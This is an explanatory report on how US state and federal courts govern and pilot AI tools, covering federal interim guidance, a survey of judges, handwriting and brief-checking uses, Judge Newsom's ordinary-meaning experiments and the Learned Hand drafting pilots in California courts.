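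Hochman told the Los Angeles Times that when an assistant or law clerk proposes a ruling before the judge has taken a position, the proposal greatly influences the judge. He worries that an AI draft would do the same. Since this objection also applies to law clerks, it cannot justify banning only AI, but it is a good reason for judges to reach their own view before they see a draft, as the three judges in Wu's report say they do. That order is harder to keep for tentative rulings, which judges prepare before they hear the lawyers argue.

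The last argument is that people obey a ruling they dislike partly because a person with the authority to decide has considered their case. Jarod Hofacket, a New Mexico trial judge who is helping to write that state's AI guidelines, compared the courtroom to a fast-food restaurant, where an employee's mistake upsets him less than a kiosk's. He said that having a human listen and come up with an answer is "part of the experience", even for people who don't like the answer.

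Researchers could test a factual claim in Hofacket's comparison by giving people the same unfavourable ruling, telling some of them that AI had prepared a summary or a draft, and asking whether they thought the process was fair. But a survey cannot settle whether a litigant has a right to a human decision. Someone could hold that a person facing eviction deserves a human judge, even if software were more accurate and most people preferred it.

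That right would rule out an AI judge. It applies less clearly to AI that sorts exhibits, and Hofacket himself is writing rules for using AI, not banning it. The difficult cases fall between these two, when an AI summary determines which facts the judge considers. Heade and Staring's argument is strongest there, because the judge may sincerely believe that the decision was independent.

### What a pause would have to achieve

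The case for waiting is weaker on what should happen in the meantime. Time alone does not make these tools reliable. Liu and colleagues found that the rate of invented citations in ChatGPT models fell sharply and then rose again in a newer one. The moratorium Jacobs proposed would have lasted almost four years, until the end of 2029, and covered tools that nobody had seen at the time of the proposal. If nobody ran studies in that time, Arizona would face the same choice in 2030, and its backlogs would be larger if Berrey is right about AI-assisted filings.

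Courts can learn a good deal about AI tools by testing them on old motions, where no litigant's rights depend on the result. A court could give an AI tool the papers from motions its judges decided years ago, and have law clerks who do not know the outcomes prepare the same motions by hand. Other reviewers could then compare the errors, omissions and total time. Confidential records would still need protection. The study also would not show how carefully a tired, busy judge reviews a draft, so a small live trial might have to follow.

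This kind of study would answer much of the objection about consent, and a court could run it under either policy, during a moratorium or before expanding supervised use. Arizona's committee could begin one before its March report. The disagreement between Jacobs and the supreme court would then narrow to what judges may do in real cases until the results arrive.

### Whether the limits need a binding rule

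People who agree that judges must decide cases can still disagree about whether to write a rule on AI use. The Center Square's *State Supreme Court hopefuls clash over AI rules for Washington judges* describes how two candidates for different seats on Washington State's supreme court took opposite sides in 2026.

Sean O'Donnell, a trial judge in King County, Washington, wants a binding rule that prohibits judges from using AI to make decisions, though he has not drafted it yet. Under the state's advisory principles, judges should use independent judgment, but breaking those principles does not carry the same consequences as breaking the code of judicial conduct, which has no specific rule on AI. O'Donnell's proposal is much narrower than the one Jacobs made in Arizona, since judges could still use AI for research and organising files.

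Karim Merchant, a criminal defence lawyer, thinks the existing code is enough. He treats AI like a law clerk available at any hour, and says judges and lawyers must independently verify everything it does. He asks what a new rule would say and why judges should not have a tool that lawyers may use. He also says AI errs significantly less often than humans, but he bases this on his own research, which is weak evidence for a statewide court policy.

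O'Donnell answers that lawyers already face institutional checks when they submit false material. The Georgia divorce and the California dog case partly support him, since the appeals courts fined the lawyers and not the trial judges. But appeals courts exist to correct judges' rulings, and a separate body usually handles judicial discipline. Staring, who chairs such a body in Arizona, thinks the general duties of competence and public confidence already apply to AI. Merchant concludes from those duties that no new rule is necessary, whereas Staring used them to argue for one.

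Merchant's question about wording is hard to answer. A rule against using AI "to make decisions" would clearly cover a judge who asks a chatbot which side should win. It is much less clear whether the rule would cover a judge who asks for the weaknesses in one side's argument, or who reads an AI summary and never opens the transcript. Merchant also opposes replacing human judgment, so a rule that only restated that principle would add a penalty without resolving the cases on which judges need help. A rule requiring judges to read the underlying record before deciding would be easier to understand, though perhaps no easier to enforce.

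California's *Administration of the Judicial Branch* lets each court decide whether to ban generative AI, but it required any court that did not ban it to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. Washington may soon have to govern AI use in practice, because its supreme court plans to buy its own AI subscription.

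## The US federal courts: interim guidance and the appeals courts' first uses

The federal judiciary chose supervised use in guidance from July 2025, before Arizona's judges argued in public about a pause. It has not published that guidance.

### The guidance of 31 July 2025

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the guidance in an October letter to Senator Grassley, which its director, Robert Conrad, sent with the explanations from Judges Wingate and Neals. A judiciary spokesperson declined to share the guidance itself, according to FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*, so outsiders have to rely on Conrad's summary, which is only a few paragraphs long.

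The guidance is for all federal judges and everyone else who works for the judiciary. Conrad called its contents "general, non-technical suggestions" and said they would serve until the judiciary has a permanent policy. The guidance is advisory, so a judge who ignores it breaks no rule unless another duty applies, such as one in the judges' code of conduct.

The interim guidance's main limit is a caution against delegating core judicial functions to AI. Conrad gave decision-making and case adjudication as examples, and few judges would dispute either. His summary doesn't settle harder cases, such as a judge who asks AI for a draft ruling before making up their mind.

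The guidance also recommends "extreme caution" when AI helps with novel legal questions. Conrad did not explain why, but a good reason is that the answers are hard to check. A law clerk has no leading case to compare them with, and a fluent argument may persuade the clerk only because nobody has written the opposing one.

Under the interim guidance, users should review and independently verify all AI output. Taken literally, this includes checking summaries for omissions, which is slow. Conrad did not say who should do the checking or how, so each chambers has to work out its own procedure, as Wingate and Neals did after their errors.

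The guidance reminds judges and staff, including those who approve the use of AI, that they are accountable for all work done with it. A manager who chooses an unreliable product therefore shares responsibility with the clerk who relies on it. On disclosure, the guidance asks users only to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

The guidance also covers data security and procurement, but Conrad gave fewer details about them. Federal chambers hold sealed evidence and unpublished drafts. Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, found that judges worry about privacy and confidentiality as well as invented cases, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). Contracts can help manage these risks by specifying what a company may keep and whether it may train on the data. Wu reports that the federal judiciary has contracts for AI tools with Thomson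 Reuters and LexisNexis.

The guidance leaves much of the rest to local choice. It encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools, and individual judges can be stricter. Paul Drutz-Hannahs, who leads the judiciary's AI pilots, told FedScoop in May 2025 that this independence is a strength because each court can test approaches that others may then copy. The Task Force that wrote the guidance was considering a website where courts could share their AI uses and policies. Such a site would be much more valuable if it included error counts, because copying is only useful if courts also hear about failures.

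Federal courts have been more willing to impose binding AI rules on the people who appear before them than on judges. In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for six western and central states, adopted a rule on AI in court filings that requires human review of every submission. It was the first federal appeals court to do so, according to *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules* (Keckley, 2026). Lawyers there must carry out this review, but for judges it is only recommended.

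### What judges do with this freedom

The best public evidence on how judges use this freedom is the Northwestern University survey that Wu cited. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a short questionnaire to federal judges in December 2025, four months after the guidance. Rodriguez, the Texas judge who described his own AI use to Wu, is a co-author, but only the Northwestern researchers saw which judge gave which answer.

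The researchers listed 1,738 active judges in four groups: appeals judges, district judges, the magistrate judges who assist them, and bankruptcy judges. They drew a random sample of 502, taking about 29% of each group, and 112 replied. Of those, 69 (just over 60%) had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only about 22% did so weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research features were the most popular, at 38%, while 29% had used ChatGPT, none of them daily.

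Legal research was the most common task, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Only two judges used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. Five said they used it to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions". If those two meant it literally, they were doing what the guidance most clearly warns against, but the answers are not precise enough to be sure. For example, fifteen judges who had reported using a listed tool said two questions later that they did not use AI in their work.

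The judges reported somewhat more use by their staff, with 40% saying that others in chambers used AI for research. The true figure may be higher, since some judges said they did not know whether their staff used it. One judge's law clerk had written a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for its own version. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Neither anecdote establishes an error rate, but the second suggests that summaries, which many people regard as a safe use of AI, can also contain fabrications.

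On chambers policy, the judges' comments are more informative than the categories they chose:

| Policy for people in chambers | Share of 108 judges | What one judge in this group added |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% | AI may not generate the content of orders, opinions or communications |
| Permitted | 25.9% | Law clerks may use AI for research, but not to reason or write |
| Discouraged, not formally prohibited | 17.6% | Chambers uses AI to summarise and transcribe hearings |
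| Formally prohibited | 20.4% | Law clerks may use Westlaw's AI for research |
| No official policy | 24.1% | Staff may not use AI to draft court documents or analyse the law |

The remaining judges had nobody working for them. A law clerk under one of these bans could use AI for research that a clerk elsewhere might avoid because there is no policy. The number of bans is therefore a poor measure of how much AI a court uses, and a new clerk would learn more from a written list of permitted tasks than from any of the five labels. Bans were much rarer among bankruptcy judges (7%) than among magistrate or district judges (about 26% each).

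Some judges wanted to use AI but lacked access to the tools. One wrote that the approved products were "basically nil". Another was waiting for access that a pilot had so far given only to certain judges and districts. A third wanted to use the AI features in Lexis or Westlaw but was not yet allowed to, although colleagues elsewhere were already using Westlaw's. Local approval seems to have produced uneven access as well as different rules.

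Only 39% of judges said their court administration had offered AI training, though about three-quarters of those offered it attended. Rodriguez, Judge Schlegel of Louisiana and Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado, founded the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium, through which judges train each other and ask questions. About 350 judges have joined, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*.

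The survey's main weakness is its 22% response rate. Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error and assumes that the 390 judges who did not answer resemble the 112 who did. The share of AI users in the whole sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 had ever used AI, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but this range is much wider than the stated margin. The direction of the error is also hard to guess, because enthusiasts may have been keener to answer, while judges who use AI quietly may have preferred not to.

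The headline of Thomsen (2026), *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, is too broad, because the data show only that most of the judges who replied had used it. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to describe the courts of appeals. Better figures may follow. In May 2026, advisers on the federal evidence rules were studying a survey of nearly 1,000 judges about AI, according to Overley (2026), *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*.

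### The Task Force and the permanent policy

The interim guidance came from an advisory AI Task Force that Conrad set up in 2025. Its members are judges, court managers, and technology and chambers staff from every type of federal court. Judge Sidney Thomas of the Ninth Circuit leads the task force, and he described its progress after the Judicial Conference met in Washington in September 2026. AI misuse was among the main topics that day, according to Overley (2026).

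InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, reports that the Task Force has 24 members and has identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. The July 2025 guidance is one of the 30. Further recommendations should follow within a year, and the subject would then go on the Judicial Conference's agenda. On that timetable, the interim guidance could be two years old before the Conference considers its replacement.

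The list of issues extends well beyond judges' chambers to information security, ethics training, costs, probation, pretrial services and the work of public defenders. Probation officers deserve particular attention because they write the report on a defendant's background that a federal judge reads before sentencing. An AI error in that report could influence a prison term even if the judge has never used AI, and a policy that covered only judges and law clerks would not address that risk.

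Thomas also emphasised the benefits, and thinks AI can modernise the courts and save money. But the public has little to judge the work by. U.S. Courts' *Judicial Conference News Releases* lists no announcements on AI. Publishing the interim guidance would be an easy first step, because general, non-technical suggestions are unlikely to help an attacker much. Judges elsewhere already have public models, such as the guidelines by Dixon and colleagues that Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* adapts.

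### Handwritten appeals in the Ninth Circuit

In April 2025, federal judges, clerks and other court staff were trying AI on routine administrative tasks, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Cautiously Experiment With AI to Speed Up Their Work* (2025). The examples Thomas gave in September 2026 are similar.

The Ninth Circuit hears appeals from nine western states and two Pacific territories. People without lawyers brought 49% of its appeals in the previous year, Thomas said, and many of them write by hand. The court uses AI to convert these papers into readable text, which saves staff time. He thinks this also helps the litigants, because a court can act only on an argument it can read. Two judges from other federal courts who answered the Northwestern survey, both neutral about AI overall, said it could be very useful for handwritten filings.

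Converting handwriting to typed text is easier to supervise than drafting. Anyone who can read the original page can check the typed version against it, without legal training. A reviewer can also find omissions by comparing the two line by line, but would have to know the whole case to find what a draft ruling has left out.

Errors can still do serious damage. If the software were 99% accurate, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would get about 20 words wrong in a prisoner's ten-page brief of 200 words a page. Most of those errors would probably be harmless, but dropping the "not" from "I did not agree to the search" would make the brief state that he agreed.

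Misreading a date is just as risky. Under the federal appellate rules, a prisoner's notice of appeal is on time if he hands it to the prison's mail system by the deadline. If the deadline is 3 March and the software reads his handwritten "1 March" as "7 March", an appeal that was on time looks late. A clerk who relied on the typed text alone, without checking the original or the postmark, would miss the error.

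A language model can make these mistakes harder to notice because it can replace a smudged word with one that fits the sentence. Older programs often produced nonsense instead, which alerted the reader. The prisoner knows what he wrote but may never see the typed version.

A few precautions would remove much of this risk. The court could keep the scanned page beside the text, have staff check every date and negative against it, and send the litigant a copy to correct. It could also test the tool by having people type out a few hundred old filings and comparing their versions with the tool's. The test should separately count errors that change a claim or a deadline, because a lost "not" and a lost "the" lower overall accuracy by the same amount.

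### Checking briefs in three appeals courts

The second use is also clerical. The federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI to check whether tens of thousands of documents meet procedural and technical requirements. For example, a federal appeals brief must have a table of contents, and the standard limit for a main brief is 13,000 words.

When a document fails the check, the clerk's office tells the party to correct and resubmit it, according to Jeffrey Sutton, a judge on the Sixth Circuit. The software does not dismiss the appeal, so a software error should delay the party but not make it lose the case.

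This work suits supervision even better than reading handwriting does. The rules are written down, and a clerk can confirm most flags in a minute or two by looking for the missing table or counting the words. The clerk needs to check only the flagged documents. The party also learns about the flag and can object to it, whereas nobody tells a litigant that the software misread a word.

Whether a clerk confirms each flag makes a large difference. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 briefs have a real defect. The software catches 950 of those but also flags 270 (3%) of the 9,000 good briefs. If notices went out unchecked, about 22% would tell people to fix a defect that did not exist. A clerk who looked at all 1,220 flags first could stop those notices and would still check almost 8,800 fewer briefs than without the software. A court could easily collect its own numbers by recording how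 often clerks overrule the tool.

A law firm that receives a mistaken notice will call the clerk's office. Someone without a lawyer is more likely to assume the court is right. A prisoner may have to rewrite the brief by hand and send it through slow prison mail before a new deadline. If no proper brief arrives in time, the appeals court can dismiss the appeal. He might also read the notice as a final rejection and give up. In either case, the flag would have ended the appeal even though nobody rejected it because of the software.

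Sutton's policy of sending documents back therefore protects self-represented litigants only if they can act on the notice. The court should write the notice in plain language and explain what is wrong, that the appeal is still pending and how to dispute the flag. The court could also accept a self-represented litigant's brief if its defects are trivial.

More of these cases are coming. Federal records analysed in *Pro Se Automation* give some independent support to Klapper's claim that chatbots help more people sue without a lawyer. The share of non-prisoner filings from people without lawyers had long been about 11% but rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, a jump with no precedent in 25 years of data. The increase was concentrated in cases, such as civil rights complaints, that depend on a well-organised account of the facts, which chatbots are good at writing. The pattern fits the claim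 but does not prove that chatbots caused the rise.

If they did, the new filings will mostly be typed, so a handwriting tool will not help with them. Several judges in the Northwestern survey complained of long, polished papers from self-represented litigants that turn out to be legally wrong. Many of those papers will pass a format check, since a chatbot can easily produce a table of contents. The judge and the law clerks will still have to work out whether the argument is any good.

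### Asking a model what words mean

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had already proposed a much more ambitious use in 2024. He suggested that judges might consult language models about the ordinary meaning of words. He made the argument in two concurrences (separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the result), and the model's answer did not decide either case.

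In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, an Alabama landscaper wanted his insurer to defend him after a child was injured on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. His policy covered landscaping, and the parties disagreed about whether this job counted. The court ruled for the insurer for a different reason, based on his answers in the insurance application. But Judge Newsom had spent a long time on the meaning of "landscaping" and found dictionaries of limited help, so he asked ChatGPT, which answered that installing such a trampoline could be landscaping.

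Judges usually give a word in a legal text the meaning that ordinary people give it. Newsom reasoned that because language models are trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing, their answers may reflect how people use the word. Judges could therefore consult them alongside dictionaries and other evidence. He acknowledged that models can generate made-up facts, that their training text leaves out some people's speech, and that lawyers might try different questions until they got the answer they wanted.

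He returned to the idea a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching the cashier, and the court had to decide whether the cashier had been "physically restrained", which would increase the recommended sentence. Precedent required the court to say yes. Dictionaries define each of the two words but not the phrase, so Newsom asked each of three models ten times what it meant. The answers differed in wording and detail but shared a core meaning. He found the variation reassuring, because people asked to define a phrase would not all use the same words either.

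The main objection is that a model's answers are not a survey of how people speak. Ten answers from one model all come from the same source, unlike the opinions of ten people. If the answers agree, the model is consistent, but it could still be wrong. Using three models helps less than it seems to, since companies train them on much of the same text. The later training that makes a chatbot helpful and polite also changes its answers, for reasons unrelated to the meaning of "landscaping".

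Newsom's defenders can point out that dictionaries have similar faults, since a small group of editors writes them and a judge can choose the one that suits the result. But a dictionary entry stays the same and the losing side can look it up, whereas a chatbot's developer may update it so that it answers differently next month, or withdraw it. Newsom partly met this concern by attaching the models' answers to his opinions, so readers could see what he had relied on.

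The interim guidance recommends independent verification of all AI output, which creates a further difficulty for claims about ordinary meaning. Verifying such a claim requires other evidence of how people use the word. The judge does not need the model if that evidence is clear, and cannot confirm what the model adds if it is unclear. At most, a model can add some weight when several imperfect sources agree, and how much depends on how often models match real speakers. Researchers could measure that by asking models and a large sample of people about the same disputed phrases, worded in several ways.

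Until then, a judge who wants to try Newsom's method could send both sides the questions and the AI's answers before ruling. In the trampoline case, the insurer could have replied that the question to ChatGPT covered only the trampoline, while the dispute also depended on what the landscaper had told the insurer about his work.

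## Drafting tools on trial in California courts

The federal appeals courts use AI to read handwriting and check the format of briefs. In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court, a state trial court, began testing a tool that can draft rulings. The tool and its maker are both named Learned Hand, after the American judge. Six civil judges have access, along with their research attorneys, who do much the same work as law clerks. According to the company's March announcement, the court receives about 1.2 million cases a year and has nearly 600 judicial officers, so the pilot involves about 1% of the bench.

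*California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk*, by Mihalovich and Johnson, is the fullest public account. The news organisation CalMatters published it in May 2026. The Los Angeles contract costs roughly $314,000 and runs into early 2027. Riverside County's trial court signed a separate $10,000 agreement in February.

### From the case file to a draft ruling

A judge or research attorney uploads the papers, and the software prepares material suited to the type of motion. For the employer's motion in the age-discrimination case, it could organise the exhibits, summarise both briefs, research the law and write a memo on the arguments. It could then draft a tentative ruling, the provisional decision that California judges often give the parties before a hearing. The software combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

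The tool also uses samples of a judge's writing, both to help reach conclusions and to draft, according to the Los Angeles Times. A draft in the judge's own style needs less rewriting, but it also gives the judge fewer reasons to check it closely, because odd phrasing often prompts an editor to look again. The risk is larger if the samples influence the conclusions. A judge who has usually ended age-discrimination suits before trial might get a draft that ends the next one too, and would probably find it convincing.

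The output links to its sources in the case file. Klapper, the company's chief executive, told the Los Angeles Times that a process called "Deep Verify" checks every sentence of a draft order to make sure the facts match the cited authorities. The links and this check should make invented cases rare and quick to expose, but they probably help much less with omissions. If the supervisor's remark about the employee's age is on page 212 of a deposition and the draft leaves it out, every link in the draft can still work.

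The pilot covers many kinds of civil motions, including summary judgment and requests to approve class-action settlements. The parties are a better second check on some of these than on others. An employee who loses a tentative ruling on summary judgment has a strong reason to read it closely and tell the judge at the hearing what it missed. In a class settlement, the lawyers on both sides have agreed to the deal and want the judge to approve it. Most of the people whose claims the deal would end are not in the courtroom, so there may be no one to object if a draft overlooks a low payment or a high legal fee.

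### Riverside's smaller test

Riverside gave seven attorneys who work on civil and probate (wills and estates) cases access to the tool. They mainly use it to write research memos that help judges reach decisions. Jason Galkin, the court's chief executive, told Mihalovich and Johnson that the attorneys do not use it for tentative rulings and are testing which tasks it can do.

Emails between the company and the court show how they chose those tasks. Klapper suggested starting with one common civil motion and expanding quickly once the tool was shown to work, and he asked which motions caused the most trouble. About two weeks later Sarah Hodgson, another court executive, named disputes over the exchange of evidence and over lawyers' fees. Fee motions look like a sensible place to start, because much of the work is comparing hours and rates with bills, and a reviewer can redo the arithmetic.

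For criminal cases, the court suggested matters with the largest paper records, such as death penalty habeas petitions (challenges to a capital conviction or sentence) and parole revocation. A summary saves the most reading when the file is long, but that is also when a fact missing from the summary is hardest to find.

### Rules for courts and advice for judges

Both pilots operate under two provisions that the Judicial Council of California, which makes rules for the state's courts, adopted in July 2025. The texts of both provisions are in its *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025). Rule 10.430 specifies what a court's AI policy must contain if the court does not ban AI. The policy must cover staff in all their work and judges in everything outside their "adjudicative role", which roughly means deciding cases. Standard 10.80 covers judges in that role.

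| Subject | What a court's policy must do (Rule 10.430, binding) | What a judge deciding a case should do (Standard 10.80, advisory) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data | Ban entering it into public AI systems | Not enter it into public AI systems |
| Unlawful discrimination | Ban using AI for it | Not use AI for it |
| Accuracy | Require reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct errors | Take such steps, including for material that others prepared |
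| Biased or offensive content | Require reasonable steps to remove it | Take such steps, including for material that others prepared |
| Disclosure | Require a label on work for the public that consists entirely of AI output | Consider disclosing AI use in any content for the public |

The policy must also require people to follow existing law and professional ethics. A court can adopt a stricter policy than the rule requires, for example by approving only certain products or tasks.

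Oddly, the rules for the same AI-drafted memo depend on who requests it. Research attorneys are court staff, so a binding policy governs them when they ask Learned Hand for a memo. If a judge requests the same memo while deciding a case, only Standard 10.80, which is advisory, applies. David Slayton, the Los Angeles court's executive officer, overstated the standard's force when he said in the company's announcement that judges "remain bound by Standard 10.80".

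Judges do have binding duties under the state's Code of Judicial Ethics. The task force that wrote the two provisions relied on that code, as it explained in a report reproduced with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). It concluded that the code probably already prohibits judges from having AI decide issues or write their opinions for them, and that the state supreme court's ethics committees should give guidance on this.

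The tool in the Los Angeles pilot drafts a tentative ruling, including the outcome, before the judge has settled on one, which seems to be part of what the task force thought the code prohibits. The court responds that judges in the pilot must review and edit a draft before they adopt it. But a judge who changes two words and signs has reviewed and edited the draft, and has still arguably let AI write the ruling, while one who reads the papers, disagrees with half the draft and rewrites it clearly has not.

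The task force received 19 comments on its proposal, and six of them asked for a complete ban on AI in adjudicative tasks such as writing opinions and orders. It replied that a broad ban would cover too much. One commenter's proposed ban on AI for any task that might affect the substance of a decision would, it said, include trusted research databases and even some grammar checkers. That objection works against the commenter's wording, but it is less persuasive against a narrower rule that a judge may not ask AI for a proposed outcome before noting their own, because grammar checkers don't propose outcomes.

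Two smaller drafting choices could matter a good deal in practice. The task force declined to define "adjudicative role" and left individual judges to decide which tasks it covers. It also removed the words "complete" and "incomplete" from the requirement to check AI material, because it wanted a duty that people could show they had met. Nobody can prove that a summary has left out nothing important, so the change is understandable. But the binding text now requires reasonable steps to check only accuracy, and a summary could omit the remark on page 212 and still be accurate in every sentence.

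Most of the state's superior courts now have AI policies, according to Mihalovich and Johnson. Of the 51 courts that had answered CalMatters' records requests, about a dozen said they use AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. The policy of the Santa Barbara Superior Court (2025) follows the statewide rule's scope and adds a useful warning that ordinary programs, such as Adobe Acrobat and Google search, have optional AI features. An employee who didn't know this could break the policy without realising they had used AI.

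California's rule and standard may not be final. In *AI's impact in California courts*, Adams and Klein describe a dispute between the state's judges and its legislature over whether judges should use these tools.

### What the courts are measuring

The Los Angeles court plans to evaluate the tool every quarter. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the court expects the same of the tool as it does of law clerks and research attorneys: accurate research, sound analysis, neutral writing that a judge can use, and reliable work. Officials would not describe in detail how they will decide whether it is safe to extend the tool to criminal and family courts. In Riverside, Galkin said the court had set no thresholds for expansion because it was still asking whether the tool helps staff at all.

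Those expectations are reasonable, but a court can apply them loosely. A supervisor who likes a new law clerk's first ten memos will usually trust the eleventh, which is fair because the clerk can explain their work. Trust in software should rest on a count of its errors. Suppose reviewers examine 50 drafts in a quarter and find no serious errors. By a standard statistical calculation, the true rate of serious errors could still be almost 6%, or about one draft in 17. Reviewers would need about 300 clean drafts to be similarly confident that the rate is below 1%. Six judges could produce that many over the pilot, but somebody would have to check each one against the full file.

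The time the tool saves should also be weighed against the contract's price. If an hour of a research attorney's work costs the court $100 (an invented figure), the contract costs the same as 3,140 hours of that work. To pay for itself during a one-year pilot with six judges, the tool would have to save each judge about ten hours a week, after subtracting the time spent checking its output. A wider licence might cost less per judge, and getting rulings sooner also has some value to the parties.

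To explain the benefit, Klapper recalls working as a law clerk, when cases sat on his desk for almost a year because he lacked five spare hours to read the motions. He also argues that hiring cannot keep up with the growth in filings. Law360 Pulse's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts* reports an estimate that AI helped with 72% of complaints from self-represented litigants in Santa Clara County in 2026, and 34% of those from lawyers. The same article warns that AI detectors can produce wildly different results. Even correct figures would show only how people write their complaints, not whether AI increased filings, since many of the plaintiffs might have sued anyway.

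Klapper does not claim that his product is free of bias, but he told CalMatters that a machine has an advantage over humans because people can test it. A court could run the age-discrimination file through the tool a hundred times with the employee aged 61 and a hundred times with her aged 35, then compare the descriptions of her testimony, which no one could do with a judge. But the public benefits only if it can see the tests. As of May the company had not published any results, and neither California court appears to have published its own since.

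### Whether the parties know

Both courts refused to tell Mihalovich and Johnson whether the people suing know the tool is being tested on their cases. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said its tests use motions that judges have already decided, separate from live cases, and that the court is months or even years away from using such a tool.

If that is right, the objection is much weaker in Los Angeles. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the court's other statements. In March, officials described the review that judges must carry out before adopting the tool's tentative rulings, and a judge would have no reason to adopt a tentative ruling on a motion that had already been decided. Slayton said that the judges and their attorneys were using the tool for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings. The contract also permits testing on live cases. The March statement may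 have described a rule for future use, or the practice may differ between chambers. A one-page public notice of what the court tests, and on which files, would settle the question.

Riverside has given no similar assurance about old motions, and its attorneys are writing memos to help judges decide.

Neither court's policy would require it to tell the parties about its AI use. Both follow the minimum in Rule 10.430, which requires disclosure only when AI wrote the whole document. The task force had first proposed disclosure whenever AI output made up a "substantial portion" of a public work. Several commenters asked whether "substantial" referred to the number of words or their importance. The task force dropped the phrase, and it also worried that a broader duty could cause unjustified mistrust of ordinary research tools. The new wording is clear, but it means that the required editing removes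 any duty to disclose an AI draft, because the document no longer consists entirely of AI output once a judge has edited one sentence.

### Criminal and family cases

The Los Angeles contract includes a plan for testing the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. For criminal cases, the plan lists motions to suppress, which ask the judge to exclude some of the prosecution's evidence, and motions for postconviction relief, which come from people who have already been convicted. Hochman, the district attorney, calls both incredibly important and does not want to risk an AI error that sends the wrong person to prison or lets a guilty one go.

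The sharpest dispute concerns the Racial Justice Act, a 2020 law that lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. Prisoners send their petitions straight to the court. At a lunch for judges in March, the two judges who lead the criminal branch said the tool could one day help with these petitions. A judge who attended recalled them saying it could generate tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or let it proceed.

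Slayton and Klapper both denied that the court has any such plan. A spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said that no work on it has begun. Klapper said that a tool for these petitions would need testing for bias and that he would develop it with the court. He called the stakes extremely high. But he had also raised the idea outside the lunch, in emails to Riverside that mentioned the Racial Justice Act as an example of work the tool might do.

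Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender who specialises in these cases, said that AI could not grasp the racial meanings that particular words carry in them. This may not be true of newer models, but the stage at which the tool would be used seems a stronger reason for caution. The court appoints a lawyer only if it finds some merit in the petition, so at the first screening a prisoner may have only a handwritten account of what a prosecutor said at trial, and no lawyer to notice if a draft denial misses the important sentence. Wrongly denying a good petition may keep a person in prison, while letting a weak one proceed takes up some of the court's time. A cautious court could use the tool only to flag petitions that deserve a closer look, and never to propose a denial.

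Slayton says the tool will stay in the civil division until the court has evaluated it and found it effective. But success with civil motions would not be good evidence that it works for criminal ones. Testing its summaries of commercial contracts would not show whether it can reliably summarize a prisoner's description of a jury selection. Even Samantha Jessner, who chairs the judges' technology advisory committee, said she had only recently learned that use might extend beyond civil cases. For ethical reasons, judges there do not take part in contract negotiations, so the people best placed to object to a use may hear of it only after the court has signed the contract.

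### Who forms the first view

A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot told the Los Angeles Times that an AI-generated tentative decision becomes a psychological reference point even for a judge who rejects it. Experiments on anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on later judgment, give some indication of how large this effect might be. The court responds by comparing the tool to research attorneys. In the company's announcement, Presiding Judge Sergio Tapia said the tool would not compromise the independence of judicial decisions.

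The existing pilot can do little to settle this disagreement if it uses only decided motions, because a judge who has already ruled on a motion formed a view of it before seeing the draft. And if that ruling is among the writing samples, the tool may appear to reason like the judge when it is partly copying. The court could avoid both problems by removing the ruling from the samples and giving the motion to a different judge. It could then show the draft to half of a group of judges before they read the papers and to the other half afterwards, and compare how often each half agreed with it.

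Riverside's refusal to draft tentative rulings removes the most obvious source of pressure on the judge. But a memo can still steer a judge without recommending a winner, for example by giving the employer's argument three pages and the employee's half a page.

### Michigan and Florida

The Michigan Supreme Court has used Learned Hand since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal, a court spokesman told the Los Angeles Times. These include criminal cases, in which Los Angeles has put off using the tool. Michigan's task is narrower, because the court is only choosing which cases to hear, but an error may be harder to see. California litigants can read a tentative ruling and argue with it, whereas a supreme court often rejects an application with almost no explanation, so the applicant cannot tell whether a summary left out the best argument.

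Patterson, the chief judge of Florida's 14th Judicial Circuit, is more cautious and uses AI to help write a ruling only after he has decided the case. This avoids most of the concern that AI could shape a judge's first view of it.

Neither account of how courts use AI includes an error rate or a timed comparison with unaided work. The most specific estimate of time saved is still the one for chronologies from Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas, but he was comparing a person's finished work with a machine's unchecked draft. Michigan could produce a better figure fairly easily by having its staff prepare a random sample of applications without the tool.

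### A new owner

Clio bought Learned Hand during the Los Angeles pilot. Law360 Pulse's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* reports that Clio announced the purchase, its first move into the judiciary, around the end of September 2026. Clio is known for software that helps lawyers run their practices, and it now offers AI for research and drafting, according to BetaKit's *Clio acquires fellow Canadian legaltech firm Jurisage*. The same company may therefore supply software to both the lawyer who writes a brief and the judge who rules on it.

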